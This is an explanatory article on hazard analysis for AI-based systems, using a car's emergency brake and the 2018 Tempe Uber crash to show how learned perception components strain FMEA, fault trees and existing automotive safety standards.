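# Systems-engineering safety for AI-based systems: hazard analysis, its gaps, and robustness, reliability and resilience

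## Hazards, failures and the methods that look for them

Safety engineering is the part of systems engineering that involves searching a design for ways it could hurt people or damage property, ideally before anyone runs the system. Engineers then change the design or add protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of the field's methods were developed for machines whose parts have written specifications and measured failure rates.

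Many newer systems are AI-based, which means they combine ordinary hardware, software and people with at least one component whose behaviour comes from artificial intelligence and is usually learned from data. Engineers disagree about how to handle such a component. Some want to extend the established methods. Some prefer STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Others try to make the whole system robust, reliable and resilient, or surround the learned component with conventional parts that can overrule it. They all assume knowledge of the same vocabulary and of two classical methods, failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis.

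### Harm, hazard, risk and failure

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its definitions from an international guide for standards writers. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Safety risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so reactor meltdowns and car crashes can be compared on the same scale. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level.

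Under this definition, no system is perfectly safe, and the threshold for acceptable risk varies by use and over time. An air force may accept a risk that is too high for an airline flying the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that no passenger would accept now. The definition depends heavily on this threshold, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public set through argument rather than measurement.

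A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm when combined with unfavourable conditions around it. A car whose brakes don't work is in a hazardous state even in an empty car park, though nobody gets hurt until someone steps in front of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is therefore a property of a system in its surroundings, never of a component alone. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

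Failure is a narrower term. A part fails when it stops meeting its specification. The NASA *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) separates failures from the wider class of faults. Every failure is a fault, but many faults involve no failed part. In the handbook's example, one leaf of a drawbridge flips up without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge has not failed, since it opened on command, but the larger system, which includes the attendant, is in a faulty state.

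A requirement states what effect a system must have on the world, but not how the system should achieve it. For example, "The autopilot keeps the aircraft within a set range of the chosen altitude" is a requirement, and the design that achieves this goes into the specification. Safety requirements add limits on what may go wrong and how often. In civil aircraft, for instance, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure condition.

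### The steps of a functional safety assessment

A car's automatic emergency brake is an example of an AI-based system. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks the people in each image. A processor runs the detector, works out whether the car is about to hit someone and, if so, commands an actuator to apply the brakes. Research teams have built and analysed such systems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of one.

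A functional safety assessment is the systematic evaluation of how such a system could fail, with the aim of designing the dangerous failures out or catching them. The National Academies break it into eight steps, which look like this for the brake:

1. **Hazard analysis.** The team lists the hazards and their causes. Two obvious ones are that the car does not brake for a pedestrian and that it brakes hard when nobody is there.
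2. **Risk assessment.** The team estimates how likely and how bad each hazard is, which sets priorities.
3. **Mitigation development.** For each risk the team works out a safeguard, such as a warning to the driver when the camera stops working.
4. **Safety requirements specification.** The safeguard becomes a requirement that someone can test: the system must warn the driver within, say, half a second of losing the image.
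5. **Design and development.** Engineers build the system to meet those requirements.
6. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the team built the system correctly, to its specification. Validation checks that it built the right system for the purpose.
7. **Maintenance and monitoring.** The operator or manufacturer watches the system in use for anomalies and wear, and repairs or updates it.
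8. **Certification and documentation.** The team records the evidence, along with every later change, and in some industries submits it to a certifying body.

In practice, engineers repeat the process until they find no new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay. After the engineers add a fire suppression system, they have to ask what happens when that system fails. The results of the analysis then go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

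The work each step takes depends on the stakes. IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, has versions for particular industries, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Assessors often express their expectations of a system as a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction might be SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. A higher level usually means more redundancy, harder testing and tighter limits on operation.

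### Failure mode and effects analysis

The first step needs a method, because people asked to think of everything that could go wrong will stop when they run out of ideas. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts instead fill in a table. They list the system's parts, write down each way a part can fail (a failure mode), and trace the effect of that one failure up to the whole system.

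Stamatelatos and colleagues analyze two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Based on experience, the analysts attribute 90 percent of amplifier failures to open circuits, which are harmless here because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5 percent are short circuits, which always take the whole system down. The last 5 percent cover 28 assorted modes that the analysts cautiously treat as fatal too. If any amplifier failure brought down the system, the system's failure probability would be about 2 in 1,000. Counting only the critical modes, each amplifier contributes 5 in 100,000 from short circuits and the same from the assorted modes, for a total of 2 in 10,000 across both. Listing the failure modes separately in a table cuts the estimate by a factor of ten and shows designers that they should worry about short circuits.

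The car industry commonly gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how hard the failure is to catch before it does damage, so a high score means poor detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough order of priority. Three rows for the emergency brake might look like this, with invented scores.

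| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image freezes on the last frame | Detector keeps examining an old picture; car does not brake for someone who has just stepped out | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | Number the frames and check that the number advances |
| Processor | Stops computing | No braking command | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | Independent timer restarts the processor and warns the driver |
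| Brake actuator | Stays released when commanded | Car does not brake by itself | 9 | 1 | 5 | 45 | Test the brake pressure at every start |

The frozen camera ranks highest because it is harder to notice, since a frozen picture of an empty street looks much like a live one. It is no more severe than the other two failures and no more frequent than the dead processor. If the frame counter lowers the detection score from 8 to 2, the product drops to 36.

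The product deserves some suspicion. The scores are rankings, and multiplying rankings can give silly results: a possibly fatal failure scored 10, 2 and 2 comes to 40, while a mild nuisance scored 4, 5 and 4 comes to 80. A sensible team looks at severity first. Nor is there one canonical form of the table. An extract in the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, for a marine ballast system, merges the columns for failure mode and cause and uses four named grades of criticality in place of numbers. (The C in FMECA stands for criticality, and marks a version of the method that examines it in more detail.)

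A bigger limitation of FMEA is that it considers failures one at a time. The table above has a row for the frozen image, but it would never include the case in which the image freezes and the frame counter is also broken. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn of teams "mistaking form for substance" and turning the project into an exercise in filling out forms. They think it is foolhardy to expect a single analyst to survey all the faults of a complex system, and they do not consider FMECA an optimal method for finding hazards.

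### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, called the top event, down to the combinations of faults that would produce it. It can therefore handle failures that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

The top event in a fault tree for the emergency brake might be "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". Analysts need to define it more exactly before they draw the tree: the function is switched on, a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the automatic brakes stay released. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, and then they spend the whole analysis on the wrong problem. Braking when nobody is in the car's path is a different top event and needs its own tree.

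The analyst then asks for the immediate cause, one step at a time. The brakes stay released either because the actuator failed to respond to a command or because no command arrived. No command arrived either because the processor failed despite receiving a picture or because there was no usable picture. There was no usable picture because the camera failed. An analyst who jumps straight from "no braking" to "no picture" misses possible failures in the actuator and the processor.

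Each "either ... or" in that chain is an OR gate: the event above it occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. For two events A and B the probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When both probabilities are small the last term hardly matters, and engineers simply add. Suppose the camera and the processor each fail at a rate of 1×10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, and the actuator at 1×10⁻⁸. (These are illustrative rates, not measurements of any product.) Then the rate for the top event is

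1×10⁻⁷ + 1×10⁻⁷ + 1×10⁻⁸ = 2.1×10⁻⁷ per hour.

This tree counts hardware only, and assumes that the detector finds the pedestrian whenever it gets a good picture.

To turn a rate λ into a probability over a time t, engineers use P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1. For an hour's drive, the probability is 2.1×10⁻⁷. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, the brake would stop working about 77 times a year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because harm occurs only if a pedestrian is also in the way and the driver does not brake.

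Each component's share of the total is often more useful than the total itself. The camera and the processor contribute about 48 percent each and the actuator about 5 percent. Halving the camera's failure rate would bring the total down to 1.6×10⁻⁷, while a perfect actuator would bring it down only to 2.0×10⁻⁷. Real trees are similarly lopsided. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event.

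These calculations depend on the failure rates, which the formula treats as constant. It therefore assumes that parts do not age during the period in question and that factory testing has already removed those that would have failed early. Good rates come from records of the same part doing the same job. Without such records, analysts use data from similar parts, suppliers' tests or, as a last resort, standard handbooks. In the handbook's sample of data from NASA's Space Shuttle risk assessment, a burst disc (a seal made to rupture under pressure) has a failure rate of 2.55×10⁻⁵ per hour, although no failures were recorded. Its error factor of 15 means that the true rate could plausibly be up to fifteen times higher or lower than the median estimate.

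### AND gates and independence

Now give the car a second camera, and let either one be enough for the detector. The branch for "no usable picture" gets an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur. The formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the two cameras fail independently, the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails, so P(B given A) is just P(B). Provided both worked at the start of the drive, the probability of losing both within the hour is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴. The cameras then add almost nothing to the sum, which falls to 1.1×10⁻⁷.

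A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The improved brake has three: failure of the processor, failure of the actuator, and failure of both cameras together. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. The aviation rule against single catastrophic faults in effect bans such cut sets when the top event is catastrophic. The emergency brake still has two, so it would not meet that rule, though the driver provides a backup.

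The assumption that parts fail independently is often false. Two cameras of the same model may have connectors from the same bad batch, or the same technician may have fitted both of them wrongly. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. In the simplest model, some fraction β of a part's failures come from causes that also make its duplicates fail. If β is 1 percent, the probability of losing both cameras within the hour is about 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹, a hundred thousand times the figure for independent failures.

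Stamatelatos and colleagues do the same calculation for three redundant parts, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the parts fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁹. If a common cause is behind 1 percent of failures, that probability rises to 10⁻⁵. Adding a fourth identical part would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too. Their examples from real hardware are mostly mundane: check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards, valves left in the wrong position after maintenance, and moisture or vibration that affects everything in the same compartment.

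This is why they call computed probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious". They argue that such results generally show only that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the event to happen. By that standard, the 10⁻¹⁴ for the two cameras is worthless as a prediction.

A fault tree also covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic for one top event, and it treats each fault as either happening or not. Under the handbook's ground rules, analysts should generally leave out conditions beyond those a part was designed for. The rules also exclude human "errors of commission", where somebody does something unforeseen, because the list of possible actions would be almost endless.

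### Where the methods came from and what they have achieved

Both methods came out of American aerospace and weapons programmes. Formal procedures for FMEA appeared in the early 1960s, and the Society of Automotive Engineers published one of the first for aerospace in 1967. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced separate standards for ships and for naval aircraft. The department cancelled it in 1998 without replacing it, but engineers in military and space work still use it widely.

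Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree to check the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* dates it to 1962, while the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, gives 1961 and credits Boeing with adapting the method for computers. The Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

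At the start of NASA's Apollo programme, the calculated probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged the agency from calculating risks at all. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The nuclear industry began quantifying risk sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been teaching its staff and contractors about fault trees since 1975, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the industry towards probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees to model whole accident sequences. The commission's course material became the standard text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). Nuclear operators now commonly update their fault trees with new failure data and use them to monitor the plant.

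The methods' achievements are harder to establish than their origins. Commercial aviation has the most impressive record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jet aircraft in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But pilot training, maintenance and regulation also contributed to that figure, and nobody can say how much of it is due to fault trees and FMEA. For nuclear power and spaceflight, the evidence is mostly testimony. Stamatelatos and colleagues credit risk assessment with finding weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. They also report resource savings of up to 40 percent with no increase in the probability of the top event, although that probability was presumably calculated from the fault tree itself.

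Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether the system and its software meet the safety requirements, even though the techniques used are fairly elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing. They trace the accidents that still happen to requirements that did not cover the hazards, and sometimes to flaws in the hazard analysis itself. Their chief example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function that could push the nose down based on the reading of one angle-of-attack sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in that sensor. An FMEA row is meant to record one part failing in one way, so the gap lay in how people carried out the analysis, not in what the method can cover.

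## How AI components break the assumptions of hazard analysis

A team can list every part of the emergency brake, draw a correct fault tree and still leave out the most common way for the brake to miss a pedestrian. Both methods rely on assumptions that hold fairly well for cameras and actuators but badly for a component such as the pedestrian detector, which learned its behaviour from pictures. Seven of these assumptions matter most, and some were already doubtful for conventional machines.

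### Harm starts with a failed part

The fault tree for the brake counted hardware only. Suppose that the detector, given good pictures, misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and that a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in every 1,000 hours of driving. (Both figures are invented, like the failure rates.) The detector then adds

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour,

about five times the hardware total of 2.1×10⁻⁷. In a fleet of a million cars, each on the road for an hour a day, that comes to 365 missed pedestrians a year.

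Even this comparison understates the detector's share of the danger. A hardware failure matters only if somebody steps out while the brake is not working. If each failure lasts half an hour on average before the driver notices, somebody steps out during about one failure in 2,000, and the hardware causes only about 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous events per hour. On these numbers the detector, which the tree leaves out, accounts for practically all of the danger.

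Nothing has failed in any of these events. A self-test at startup would find no problem, and a fresh copy of the software would miss the same person. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which means that a part works as built but not well enough for the situation.

A fault tree may include faults without a failed part, like the drawbridge that opened at the wrong moment. An analyst can likewise add a row for "detector does not mark a pedestrian", but there is little to write in it. For a camera, an engineer can list failures such as a frozen image, a loose connector or a cracked lens, each with its own safeguard. For the detector, the same engineer can offer only some guesses (dark clothing, rain, an odd posture) and an average miss rate from a set of test pictures.

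The National Academies found in 2025 that machine-learning components have significant error rates, because sensors never capture the whole scene and learning is statistical by nature. They conclude that the rest of the system has to allow for these errors. For example, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better look. For this to work, the component also has to report how uncertain it is, and the reports have to be calibrated. When it gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of three places, the pedestrian should end up in one of them 99 percent of the time.

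### Correct behaviour is written down

An analyst needs a specification to recognise a failure. For a pedestrian detector, "mark every pedestrian" is a requirement, but nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task.

The National Academies point out that, in practice, the training examples serve as the specification. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture. To cover the gaps, engineers rely on smoothness, meaning that a picture between two training pictures should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble achieving this.

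The examples also contain mistakes. People label them by drawing a box around each object and naming it, and sometimes they leave out a box or choose the wrong name. A detector that learns a wrong label still conforms to its specification, so verification loses much of its value. The labels may also leave some cases unclear, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

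The Academies want engineers to specify a learned component by the amount of training data and how that data must vary, for example in the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. They say engineers still need new tools to do this.

Formal verification is a partial solution. It proves mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a given range. But researchers measure progress on small networks and datasets of small images, and the National Academies say the methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The provable properties are also narrow. A typical proof shows that tiny changes to an image's pixels won't change the network's answer, but a change in the weather usually can't be described as a set of simple changes to an image.

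### Operating conditions can be listed

Conventional parts come with limits on temperature, voltage or vibration, which also limit the conditions a hazard analysis has to cover. The equivalent for an AI-based system is its operational domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A domain such as "city streets, up to 45 mph, no snow" leaves nearly everything that varies in a picture of a street unspecified.

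A distribution shift is a difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training images left out part of the operational domain, or because the team used simulated images for scenes too rare or dangerous to film. It can also arise when the mix of cases changes. Training tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a veterans' hospital.

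Many systems also work in what the Academies call open worlds, where new things appear even inside the operational domain. For example, a new type of vehicle may appear on the same streets in the same weather. The system needs a novelty detector to recognise unfamiliar objects and a second monitor to recognise when the system has left its domain. Both may depend on learned components and make errors. A car restricted to motorways in good weather can check its position by satellite, but it may have to check for fog with a camera whose view the fog has already degraded.

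A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar ones. But networks learn only the features they need for the training task. If height and width are enough to tell cars from pedestrians, a network need not represent texture, and it may represent a cardboard cut-out of a car the same way as a real car. The detector will not flag an object as new if it differs from the training data only in a feature that never varied there.

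Novelty detectors are also difficult to test. Engineers need examples of novel objects, but they usually want to train on any examples they have, and those objects are then no longer novel. If they hold some back for the test, the measured error rate is valid only if those objects resemble the novel objects the system later encounters. The Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment. The evidence for a novelty detector therefore depends on how well somebody imagined the situations missing from the engineers' list, which are the situations the detector is meant to cover.

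### Errors are independent and have stable rates

The emergency brake processes many frames per second, which should give it several chances to detect a pedestrian. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the car has time for ten frames before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰.

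Now suppose the misses have a common cause. One encounter in ten happens in the dark, where the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, and in the other nine it misses none. The miss rate per frame is still 0.1, but the probability of missing all ten frames is also 0.1, a billion times what it would be if the misses were independent. Even if the detector had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the pedestrian in each dark frame, it would still miss all ten frames in about 3.5 percent of all encounters.

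Real frames probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but consecutive pictures of the same person in the same light have a lot in common. An analyst who multiplies per-frame miss rates makes the same mistake as one who treats two cameras from the same bad batch as independent, but the resulting error is much larger. A second detector may not help much. If it was trained on the same pictures, it may well miss the same people, and multiplying the two miss rates at the AND gate would then greatly understate the chance that both detectors fail.

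The formula for hardware also assumes a constant failure rate. A detector's overall miss rate is an average over situations, so it changes when the mix of situations does. Suppose nine in ten encounters happen in daylight, where the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 9,000, and one in ten happens at night, where it misses 9 in 1,000. The average is 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer sells the car somewhere with long winter nights, and half of the encounters happen in the dark, the average rises to about 1 in 220, even though the detector hasn't changed or aged.

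The theory behind most learning algorithms does not cover this case. According to the National Academies, it has traditionally assumed a single, fixed distribution of inputs, and the algorithms break down when that distribution changes. The Academies found that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across the domain. They want accuracy verified separately in each part of the domain, which would at least expose the night-time figure in the example. This leaves open whether testing can establish such figures with enough confidence.

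### The design stays fixed after the analysis

A hazard analysis describes one design, so engineers are supposed to revisit it when they change the design. With conventional systems, they can often limit this review to the parts they changed.

Change is part of normal operation for a learned component in an open world. The National Academies found that such systems need an "outer loop" in which the operator detects novel objects, collects pictures of them, retrains the perception system and adjusts the controller to respond properly. Otherwise, the system becomes outdated as its environment changes.

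Retraining can alter a network's response to any picture, including those it handled correctly before. If the manufacturer of the emergency brake retrains the detector to recognise a new kind of electric scooter, the miss rate for scooters presumably falls, but the rate for children or wheelchair users may rise or fall. The team has to measure those rates again.

This also weakens operating records, one of the best sources of failure rates. Nuclear operators can refine a fault tree with years of records because the valves in those records are much like the valves in the plant. If a carmaker replaces its detector every few months, much of its record describes software no longer in the cars. An analyst who keeps using the old failure rate will miss any hazard introduced by an update.

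### Faults can be traced and repaired

When a camera freezes, an engineer can take it apart, find the cause and correct it in every other camera of that model. But a detector that misses a pedestrian may have no faulty part, such as a loose connector, for the engineer to find.

The National Academies explain spurious correlation with the example of an image classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Bears and snow appeared together in the training pictures, but snow isn't part of what makes an animal a bear. If the test pictures contain the same correlation, the test will not expose the problem, which may appear only when somebody shows the system a dog in snow. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to rely on pavements or crossing stripes.

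Engineers can look for false links by swapping the backgrounds of test images and seeing whether the answers change. They can also use tools that highlight the image regions behind an answer, or that look for the training examples that influenced it. The National Academies compare such tools to debuggers and describe them as labour-intensive. A team can break a false link by adding suitable pictures, such as bears without snow, but only if it has anticipated the link.

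How to fix an error depends on its source. Errors from too little data will decrease with more data, while errors from a noisy sensor or careless labelling require a better sensor or better labels. Training cannot enable a camera to see a person standing behind a parked van.

### Nobody is choosing the inputs to cause errors

The occurrence score in an FMEA and the rates in a fault tree describe accidental failures. A detector's estimated miss rate similarly comes from images that nobody chose in order to cause misses.

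An adversarial input is one designed to cause an error. In late 2020 RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, included an ordinary network that correctly labelled 94.78 percent of test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Its accuracy fell to 0.00 percent when attackers could change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent. The best network on the leaderboard at the time still labelled 65.87 percent correctly under attack.

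Defended networks have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them, all from RobustBench and all hardened by adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The best one for the same test labels 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28 percent under attack, so an attacker can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of them. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the networks average 46.69 percent under attack, even though the attacker may change each value only half as much.

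Hardening also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel matched nearly all of the hardened networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of the matches are only approximate, but the exact ones give a similar range of 4.0 to 14.0 points. An emergency brake that uses a hardened network could therefore miss more pedestrians on ordinary days in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

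None of these networks detects pedestrians, and someone who can edit pixels inside a car's computer could probably do worse things to it. But the National Academies note that research groups have also fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. A sticker that works on one car may work on every car with the same software, so it could be a common cause of failure across the fleet. An analyst who enters only the accidental miss rate will leave this hazard out.

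### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The right-hand column of the table matches each step to an assumption.

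| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Assumption it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman; software classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Harm starts with a failed part: the sensor worked, the label was wrong |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her as an unknown object; software predicted that she would stay where she was | Correct behaviour is written down: the rule for unknown objects did not fit a person in motion |
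| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between vehicle and unknown object several times | Errors are independent: they recurred, and each switch erased her earlier positions |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Software classified her as a bicycle and soon predicted that she would continue along the next lane | Operating conditions can be listed: the design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk |
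| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; software planned to steer around her | Correct behaviour is written down: the same rule still treated her as stationary |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software held back braking for one second | Harm starts with a failed part: the delay worked as designed |
| 0.2 | Software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Errors are independent: the human backup was looking at her phone until about a second before impact |

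The system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, so an FMEA of the hardware would not have revealed the problem.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why almost six seconds of tracking helped so little. The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It predicted that a newly classified vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. The discarded positions would probably have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever its class. The rule for unknown objects was also nearly the opposite of the National Academies' later advice to give a wide margin to any novel object that looks capable of moving.

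Uber's engineers worried that the system would detect emergencies that did not exist and brake violently, so they added the one-second delay to give it time to check and the operator time to take over. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the system could brake at maximum force only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

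People wrote these rules, and conventional hazard analysis could have questioned them. The NTSB also held that Uber should have anticipated pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operator training covered such pedestrians, and operators reported meeting them occasionally. The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that learned components create hazards nobody can foresee. It better supports the claim that a perception error can pass through a chain of ordinary design decisions without any part failing.

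The human backup shows the problem with independence most clearly. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down towards her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. A fault tree would place the software and the operator under an AND gate, as if her attention did not depend on how well the software drove. Research that the NTSB cites found that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that rarely fails, which implies that improving the software makes the operator a less dependable backup.

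Uber's design changes had also removed protection. The company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Volvo's own emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle gave broadly similar results.

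The fault was easier to trace in the written rules than in the classification. The investigators say the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But they also say it could identify pedestrians in such places and lacked only a rule for predicting where they were heading, so it is unclear why the software took her for a vehicle. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, so the assumption about attackers played no part.

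After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, and added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. According to the NTSB, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of a single night, and the new version contained other changes too, so the result cannot show which repair mattered. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false emergency braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph its cars had been allowed to reach in Tempe.

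## The case for extending the established methods and standards

Safety engineers might have prevented the Tempe crash by asking what the software would do about a pedestrian in the middle of a block, and what could happen during the one-second delay. Neither question required new science. Many safety engineers conclude that their discipline is sound and needs only new failure categories, new kinds of evidence and some extra steps for components that learn.

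McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case for extending established methods in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They argue that the basic principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, although the methods need supplements. Driverless trains have a good safety record on London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. McDermid and colleagues see the main difficulty with newer systems as the need for a machine to make decisions in complicated surroundings without understanding them as a human would. They rank the use of machine learning second.

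Safety engineers have also extended their methods before, to conventional software. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of the kind used in a fault tree, and every copy contains the same mistakes from the first day. Engineers kept fault trees for the hardware and added rules for specifying, reviewing and testing the software, with stricter rules where a mistake could do more harm. Extending the methods to learned components would follow the same approach and keep the analyses that already work. For example, the camera in an emergency braking system can still freeze, and engineers will still find that failure with an FMEA.

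### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry has already made one large addition to its safety standards. ISO 26262, its functional safety standard, covers malfunctions, such as a frozen camera or a bug in the braking software. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

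Under ISO 21448, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that turn them into dangerous behaviour. The pedestrian detector might have the insufficiency of needing a certain contrast between a person and the background, and a low sun behind the pedestrian would be a triggering condition. The team can address the insufficiency by fitting a camera that copes better with glare, or respond to the triggering condition by making the car slow down when the sun is low. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone because the car has an emergency brake.

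ISO 21448 divides all possible scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the team knows about a scenario and whether the system behaves safely in it. For the emergency brake, these areas might contain the following cases.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the scenario | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight | Area 2: an adult crosses with the low sun behind them |
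| The team does not know the scenario | Area 4: someone crosses on stilts, and the detector marks them | Area 3: someone crosses in an inflatable costume, and the detector ignores them |

(The bottom row cheats a little, since naming a scenario makes it known.)

For area 2, the team uses fairly ordinary safety engineering. It improves the design or restricts where the function operates, and then tests the result. To find the scenarios in area 3, engineers drive test cars on public roads, vary conditions at random in simulations and collect reports from cars already on sale. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1. The team can never show that area 3 is empty, but it may release the car once it can argue that the remaining risk from both unsafe areas is acceptable.

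A scenario counts as "known" only if the people doing the analysis know about it. Uber's operators knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of a block, but the software made no provision for them. A proper SOTIF analysis would have put the scenario in area 2, and somebody would have had to address it. In that respect, the Tempe crash supports the case for extending the established methods.

### Standards written for AI

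ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends two car standards to AI components, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It includes a causal model for tracing an unsafe output back to its sources. It also defines a life cycle for datasets, with requirements, design, verification, maintenance and a separate safety analysis. It also covers confidence in the software tools used for training and the approval of a component after retraining.

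ISO/PAS 8800 covers some components that ISO 21448 leaves out. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance doesn't need to understand its surroundings, so ISO 21448 doesn't apply to it, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. However, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to the older standards, so it relies on someone having already identified hazards such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian.

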